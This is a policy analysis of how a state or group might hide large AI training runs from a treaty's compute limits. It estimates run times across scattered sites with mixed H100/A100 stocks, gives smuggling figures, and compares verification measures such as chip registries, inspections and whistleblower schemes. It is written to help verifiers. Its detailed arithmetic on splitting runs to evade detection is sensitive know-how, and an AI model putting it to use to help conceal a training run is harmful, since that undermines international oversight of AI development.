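Under today's conditions, each year chips deliver 1.37 times as much compute per dollar, software becomes 3 times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. The formula adds the natural logarithms of these factors (0.31, 1.10 and 1.25) to get 2.67 per year, so the limit is 1/2.67, or 0.375 years (4.5 months). For a world under the draft treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending. The logarithms then add up to 0.49, which raises the limit to about two years (740 days).

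The formula fits a buyer of chips better than the owner of a covert stock. An owner who cannot get new chips gains nothing from waiting for better ones, so software progress is the only reason to delay. Considering only software progress at Rahman's treaty rates, runs of up to two and a half years would be worthwhile. The risk of discovery favors shorter runs, because each extra month gives inspectors and informants more time to expose the project.

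Shortening the runs from 740 days to six months would cut their total computation to about a quarter. The two-site run would reach about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well below 10^24, and the 625-site run would reach 9.4 × 10^24, just short of 10^25. This conflicts with Rahman's claim that the same set-ups would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. To match the 740-day totals in six months, an owner would need more than four times as many chips, because efficiency falls as sites are added.

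### Text, breakdowns and extrapolation

Rahman acknowledges that the model assumes plenty of good training text. According to the paper, the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, but the table implies more. Dividing the operations performed by 6 × parameters gives about 29 trillion tokens for the 34-site run and 235 trillion for the 10^26 run. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. An owner without enough text would have to repeat it, and an AI model learns less from repeated text.

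The model also assumes that all sites finish on time. Rahman argues that software can handle late sites, for instance by averaging once 90% of the updates have arrived and adding the rest to the next round. The test by Douillard and colleagues with lost updates supports this for training, but people would still have to repair failed machines. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, the 75,000 chips in the largest run would have roughly 27,000 failures in 740 days, spread over 4,706 sites.

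Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated runs extend these trends to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The efficiency of pipelines is especially uncertain. With eight stages and cautious assumptions about activation compression, the pipeline factor drops to 0.56, which would nearly halve the adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run. Rahman still expects scattered training to cross the thresholds, but considers the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP substantially uncertain.

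### What verifiers can do

Rahman compares six measures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
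| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

The study recommends the last four. Traffic monitoring does badly because a site in these scenarios needs less than 40 Mbps, while the average US connection downloads at 310 Mbps.

The draft treaty's definition of a cluster now includes a memory limit. The original definition counted only computing speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. The new definition, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains, also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes. It would cover every site in the runs with 7, 34, 101 and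 625 sites, because each site exceeds that limit. Standard servers with eight H100s have 640 gigabytes and stay exempt.

The limit reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that an owner would need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. MIRI's earlier announcement had said that costs would nearly double, but under either estimate the added cost matters less than the number of sites.

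More sites mean more purchases, more technicians and more places that an inspector might visit. If each site had a 1% chance per year of being discovered, independently of the others, all 34 sites would have a 50% chance of staying undiscovered for two years. With 170 sites, the chance would fall to 3%. In practice, one discovery can lead to the rest, which makes large networks even more fragile. But some newer training methods keep running when sites drop out, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to suspected sites instead of visiting them one by one.

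Whistleblower programmes would work immediately, without any new hardware. Rahman models them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Insiders in another state's secret project would be much harder to reach, which is why the programmes are rated low against states. Inspections have a precedent in the 18 visits a year that the United States and Russia allowed at each other's nuclear facilities.

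A registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Chips could also prove their location by answering coded messages from known servers. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond places the chip within 150 km of the server. Current chips lack this function, and many cannot have it added later, so their location could not be verified this way for as long as they remain useful. Ansari reports a similar problem with meters built into chips to count operations. One estimate is that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

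Rahman's results also show why bandwidth caps are appealing. Cutting bandwidth from 1 Gbps to 10 Mbps per site raises the requirements for a 10^25 FLOP run from 16 sites and $13 million to 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion. Rahman rejects caps on ordinary internet connections as politically unacceptable, but that objection doesn't apply to declared data centres.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a cap of this kind in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Their study appears to be the only later one that discusses Rahman's, and no detailed critique of his model seems to have been published. They also address a different problem: how the owner of a declared data centre could show that its chips are serving users, not training new models.

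Sarbakysh and Moskvin used four A100s in two servers. Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model sent about 2 gigabytes per second between the servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes for answering text queries. DiLoCo with 500 inner steps cut total training traffic about a hundredfold, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second easily detected. The test did not include the streaming version of DiLoCo, which avoids such bursts, and the data centre's owner could falsify the monitoring software. They present their work as a starting point.

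### Sites or chips?

Several researchers think governments should worry less about where chips are and more about who has them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralised training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, however many buildings they use, and governments can track their purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

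This argument is strong for private developers at the frontier, but it applies less well to a state that already has its chips and controls its own cloud companies. Transformer also reports that secret sites would need conspicuous new fibre links, but low-communication methods have made that doubtful. The article warns that reinforcement learning could weaken its argument.

In the same article, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Pluralis has since trained a model partly on gaming chips, but with only 1/16,000 of Grok 4's compute, so Erdil still seems right about frontier models. His view is compatible with Rahman's results, which assume data-centre chips on home-grade connections.

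Kryś and colleagues argue that distributed and decentralised training call for different responses. When one organisation runs all the sites, governments can hold it responsible. Their main worry then is that a developer might split a run among several cloud companies so that none sees its full size. They want these companies to identify their customers and share information, and consider progress on this too slow. A fully decentralised run by volunteers might have no operator whom a government could order to stop, but it could also spread control over AI more widely and allow training on private data that never leaves its owner. Kryś and colleagues still see a use for export controls because they expect big companies, which have more chips and can adopt the same methods, to stay ahead.

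Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each part of an agreement would work as the forbidden amount of compute gets smaller. They argue that tracking new chips should remain workable at any scale because few companies make advanced chips and the memory they use. Monitoring chips at declared facilities should also remain workable, though at a higher cost. Finding hidden sites would fail first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a single satellite-imagery study, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. They think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if an owner actively hides them.

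The 625 sites in Rahman's table together hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors cannot find one site holding all of them, its owner has no need to split the chips into hundreds of smaller groups and accept the penalty. A registration limit of 16 chips therefore helps only if verifiers can find unregistered chips by other means, such as sales records or informants.

Chip tracking cannot yet fill that gap for existing chips. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips produced so far, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run needs about 75,000 chips, so records accurate to within a few tens of thousands could rule it out. His 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP runs need only 544 and 32 chips, respectively.

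## How much longer would a scattered, mixed stock take than a single cluster?

Eight sites with a mix of H100s and A100s could finish a large training run in roughly 1.1 to 1.9 times the time a single cluster would need. If the same chips were spread over 100 sites, the run would take about three times as long as on a single cluster, and possibly five times. These figures combine losses from separate experiments, because no public run has used mixed chips, distant sites and tens of thousands of accelerators at once.

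### The formula

The estimate compares a scattered stock with the same chips in one cluster, with the work perfectly shared:

time multiplier = splitting penalty / (balancing efficiency × computing share)

The splitting penalty is the extra compute a run needs because its replicas train separately. Balancing efficiency is the mixed chips' speed as a share of their speed if the work were shared perfectly. The computing share is the fraction of time that chips are not waiting for data from other sites.

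Some published figures already include more than one of these losses. INTELLECT-1's 36% utilisation across three continents includes the waiting during exchanges, so an estimate based on it needs a computing share of 1 to avoid counting the waiting twice. The estimates below start from 35%, a plausible utilisation for a single cluster, which already accounts for local traffic and ordinary stragglers.

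Rahman's efficiency factor combines the losses from inner steps, compression and many replicas. It replaces the splitting penalty, so the two should not be multiplied together. The time faster sites spend waiting for slower ones can count as either a balancing loss or a communication loss, but not both.

### The stock in one cluster

Suppose an owner wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 24,000 H100s and 24,000 A100s. This is about 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-5 and a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. The chips have a combined peak speed of 31.2 exaFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, equal to about 31,600 H100s. At 35% utilisation, training would take 106 days.

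| Arrangement | Duration | Time multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, work perfectly shared | 106 days | 1 |
| One cluster, H100s only | 139 days | 1.3 |
| One cluster, equal work for every chip | 221 days | 2.1 |
| One cluster, A100s only | 442 days | 4.2 |
| One of eight equal sites, alone | 847 days | 8 |
| Eight sites, small losses | 112 days | 1.06 |
| Eight sites, larger losses | 200 days | 1.9 |
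| 100 sites, Epoch AI's penalty curve | 327 days | 3.1 |
| 100 sites, Rahman's efficiency alone | 410 days | 3.9 |

### Eight sites

Each of the eight sites has 3,000 H100s and 3,000 A100s. In the better case, the chips share the work perfectly, spend 94.5% of their time computing and incur no splitting penalty. The run then takes 106 / 0.945, or 112 days.

A penalty of exactly 1 is realistic if dedicated fibre lets the sites average their gradients at every step. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used, each site would have to send at least 0.8 terabits per second. Epoch AI's design for 23 much larger sites had an expected loss of less than 5%, so 94.5% is reasonable here too.

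Without such fibre, the owner would need DiLoCo. The 200-day case assumes a balancing efficiency of 84%, the same computing share and a penalty of 1.5:

106 × 1.5 / (0.84 × 0.945) = 200 days

The 84% comes from a test in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A Google team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips from two TPU generations. The slowest group was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When a central program waited for all eight groups before each update, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, which is near the bottom of the 80 to 95% range that the balancing experiments support.

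The Google team also found a way to avoid the loss. Once one group had reported, the program gave others a short grace period to join, then went ahead. Goodput rose to 100%, and the average benchmark scores hardly changed (55.3 instead of 54.4 on text, 37.0 instead of 37.6 on images). Without the grace period, the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7.

An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, a far larger gap than the speed differences in that test. The test is therefore weak evidence about a run where some sites have only old chips and others only new ones. In this example every site has the same mix, so most of the balancing happens on fast local networks.

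Lidin and colleagues report the 94.5% computing share for Covenant-72B. They calculate 82.1% for INTELLECT-1 and cite 95.7% for an earlier run with an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 participants. Covenant-72B's reported link speeds don't fit its exchange times, so the 94.5% needs a separate check for this stock. If the eight sites exchange 4-bit numbers every 100 steps and the chips wait for each exchange, each site would need a link of about 29 Gbps to reach that share. If exchanges overlap with training, an average of 1.7 Gbps is enough and the chips hardly wait.

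The penalty of 1.5 is probably too high for a run of this size, since Charles and colleagues' results imply only 1.25 at 2.4 billion parameters. With a penalty of 1.25, the run would take 167 days instead of 200.

### A hundred sites

Suppose the owner divides the same stock among 100 sites, each with 240 chips of either type. The curve fitted to Epoch AI's two figures gives a penalty of 100^0.195, or 2.45. With the other losses unchanged, the run takes 327 days.

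Rahman's simulator gives an efficiency of 0.26 for 101 sites. Dividing 106 days by 0.26 gives about 410 days. Including the losses from balancing and waiting raises the estimate to 517 days.

These longer estimates are only indicative, because Rahman modelled a 160-billion-parameter model trained across sites with 16 chips and a 100 Mbps connection each. The sites in this example are about 20 times as fast, and the model would be several times larger. Larger models seem to suffer less from splitting, so 0.26 may be too pessimistic, but that figure is extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 replicas.

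### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. "AdamW" and "best optimisers" refer to Belilovsky and colleagues' tests with 512-million-parameter models. Their largest runs had 96 replicas, so the 100-site results in those rows are rough.

| Assumption | 8 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 200 days | 327 days |
| No splitting penalty | 133 days | 133 days |
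| Penalty with the best optimisers | 153 days | 320 days |
| Penalty with AdamW | 200 days | over 1,100 days |
| Penalty from Rahman's simulator | 223 days | 517 days |
| Perfect balancing | 168 days | 275 days |
| No waiting for exchanges | 189 days | 309 days |
| Computing share of 83%, as in INTELLECT-1 | 228 days | 373 days |
| A100s left out | 221 days | 362 days |

With eight sites, no single change shortens the run by more than about a third or lengthens it by more than about 15%. With 100 sites, the length of the run depends almost entirely on the splitting penalty, and it could exceed three years if the training method works poorly with many replicas.

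If utilisation is the same in both arrangements, it scales all the durations equally and doesn't affect the multiplier. Assuming equal utilisation favours the scattered stock. Covenant-72B reached an estimated 22% and Pluralis-8B 24%. If scattered sites reached only 24% and a single cluster reached 35%, every multi-site duration would grow by almost half.

Pluralis-8B also provides a rough check on the formula. It processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak speed as an ordinary H100 cluster, which implies a time multiplier of about 1.6 before any splitting penalty. The formula gives 1.26 for the same losses in the standard case. Part of the difference probably comes from the gaming chips and unreliable machines in the Pluralis run, but 1.26 is still better read as what a competent team could achieve than as an average.

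Eight-bit arithmetic could shorten every run. If the H100s reached 35% of their 8-bit peak, a single cluster would finish in 60 days instead of 106. The A100s would then contribute only 14% of the total speed, so the owner would have even less reason to include them.

### When another site helps

The calculations so far are for a fixed stock of chips divided among sites. Each doubling of the number of sites lengthens the run by about 14%, because 2^0.195 is about 1.14, so the shortest run always uses the fewest sites.

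An owner who can add sites faces a different choice. Each new site of equal size brings more chips but also raises the penalty. Useful compute is proportional to

M / M^0.195 = M^0.805

so eight sites do the work of 5.3 sites that lose nothing. The eighth site adds about 54% of what a site would achieve alone, and the hundredth adds about a third. On this curve, more sites always help, though each helps less than the one before.

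Each new site has to add enough speed to offset the penalty it adds, though. Going from one site to two raises the penalty by 14%, so the second site should have at least 14% of the first one's speed. A ninth site needs only about 2.3% of the other eight's combined speed. These minimums take the curve literally, and a small site with a small share of the text might disturb the training less than the curve implies.

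The curve no longer applies once a site can't hold the model in memory. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^26 FLOP run trains about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. To make up for a penalty of 2.45, the owner would need to train roughly 1.4 trillion parameters on 29 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model needs 23 terabytes. If all the A100s are the 80-gigabyte version, each of the 100 sites has 38 terabytes, which is enough. If the same chips were split across more than about 160 sites, the model would no longer fit, even before counting activations.

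The problem is much worse if each site has only 16 chips, the most that could go unregistered under the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit Rahman recommends. The stock would fill 3,000 such sites, each able to hold a model with about 80 billion parameters. Spending 10^26 FLOP on a model of that size would take 208 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. The owner could instead link several sites into a pipeline, but would need much more bandwidth.

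Batch size also limits the number of sites. If 100 sites share a batch of 63 million tokens, each gets about 150 passages of 4,000 tokens per step. With 3,000 sites, each gets about five, too few to keep a pipeline busy. A larger batch would give each site more passages but would waste compute.

### Delays before and during the run

All these durations are for training that starts at full speed and never stops. Interruptions and slow periods make real runs longer. They added about 45% to INTELLECT-1's run and 18% to Pluralis-8B's.

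A state could probably do better, since it wouldn't have to wait for volunteers. Meta's large runs had a goodput of 90 to 97%. Adding 5 to 45% to the training time seems reasonable for scattered sites, and gives 210 to 290 days for eight sites and about 340 to 475 days for 100 sites. A single cluster that lost 5 to 10% of its time would take 111 to 118 days.

Rahman calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 run had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 48,000 chips would have about 23 failures a day, or about 4,600 in the 200-day run and 7,500 in the 327-day run. Older chips might fail more often.

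Splitting the run does reduce the computing time lost to each failure, because the other sites can continue. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated chips that each failed once a year on average. Goodput was 88% for a single run on 150,000 chips and 98% for eight independent groups. The Google team's rule of thumb is that a run with M groups has about the same goodput as an undivided run with 1/M as many chips. For this stock, that means about 95% in one cluster and 99% across eight sites. The gain of four percentage points offsets only a small part of the splitting penalty, and would be smaller at Meta's lower failure rate.

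**Lost sites.** If one of eight sites drops out halfway through, the run takes about 211 days instead of 200. If four drop out, it takes about 275 days. When participation in Covenant-72B fell short, Lidin and colleagues held the learning rate constant for 13,500 extra steps so that the run could reach its target number of tokens.

The Google team also tested the reverse case, in which extra groups join for part of the run. Doubling the number of groups for half of the training compute cut training time by 25% without harming the model. That is exactly the saving expected if joining takes no time, so the test is better evidence about model quality than about the time lost when groups join.

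There is little evidence on how long it takes to prepare such a run. The team would have to install compatible software everywhere, test the links and find good training settings. Charles and colleagues found that the best setting for DiLoCo's outer optimiser hardly depends on model size, so a team can tune it on small models. Preparation might plausibly take one to three months, but this is a guess. Much of the work could happen before the owner connects the sites, so inspectors should not count on it as warning time.

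### Is such a stock realistic?

No international agreement on AI training is in force, so there is no public estimate of chips hidden from one. The closest evidence is on chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The stock in this example is about 5% of the central estimate and 11% of the lower bound.

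A single case can also be larger than this stock. Prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggest that about 111,000 H100-equivalents are missing. Neither figure is proven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

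The estimate comes from two methods. The first starts from alleged diversions and assumes that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80%. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Their similarity gives the estimate some support, but the assumed detection rate comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be detected at different rates than chip diversion.

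CNAS (2025), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 online marketplace listings in China for export-controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Trade records are consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. These sources probably cover many of the same chips, so adding their figures together would double-count them.

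The example is therefore realistic in size, but less so in who owns the chips. Many buyers each hold part of the smuggled stock, and much of it moves in orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A government would have to collect those chips or coordinate their owners before it could train one model on them. It could also hold back chips it had bought legally before an agreement began, which smuggling data can't count.

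The mix of chips in the example is somewhat dated. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s made up about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, and that newer B200s and B300s made up about half in 2025. An owner with B200s would need fewer chips for the same speed. At Rahman's prices, the chips in this example cost about $770 million, or $1.5 billion with servers and networking, which a large state could easily afford.

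### What a verifier should conclude

Verifiers get almost as little warning of a training run split across a few large sites as of one on a single cluster. With fast links, splitting a 10^26 FLOP run across eight sites instead of one delays it by about a week. Even with slower links and imperfect balancing, the delay is about three months. A verifier who counts each site separately would expect the run to take more than two years. Verifiers should therefore add up all the chips one owner could connect. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

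The warning time also depends on where the limit lies. The table uses the standard losses and applies the same multipliers to every run.

| Compute limit | One cluster | 8 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 days | 2 days | 3.3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11 days | 20 days | 33 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 106 days | 200 days | 327 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 years | 5.5 years | 9 years |

This stock could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within days, even if it were split across 100 sites. Smaller models have higher splitting penalties, so the run may take two or three times longer, but inspectors would still have so little time that they would need to find the chips before it began. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they would have several months to detect a run in progress. A stock of this size could hardly exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

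Inspectors can slow a run even if they find only part of the stock. If they remove half of the sites before training starts, the run takes about 1.75 times as long, whether the owner began with eight sites or 100. The time doesn't double because fewer sites also mean a lower penalty.

Incomplete records of old chips are a smaller problem than incomplete records of new ones, at least while the old chips are a minority of the computing power. Removing all the older A100s would lengthen the single-cluster run from 106 days to 139, while removing all the newer H100s would lengthen it to 442.

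Hundreds of small sites are harder to spot individually, but there are more of them to find and they have to operate for longer. Eight sites running for 200 days add up to 4.4 site-years, and 100 sites running for 327 days to 90. At the earlier example's 1% yearly chance of discovery per site, the eight sites would have a 96% chance of finishing unnoticed and the 100 sites a 41% chance.

Large sites are also easier to find, which affects this comparison. If a site's chance of discovery were proportional to its number of chips, the 100 sites would still face about 1.6 times the single cluster's total risk, because their run lasts longer. Their risk would be lower only if detection became much harder as sites shrank. That is possible for satellite images and power records, since Scher and colleagues expect small clusters to be much harder to find. It is less likely for informants and purchase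 records, because every extra site means more staff and purchases.
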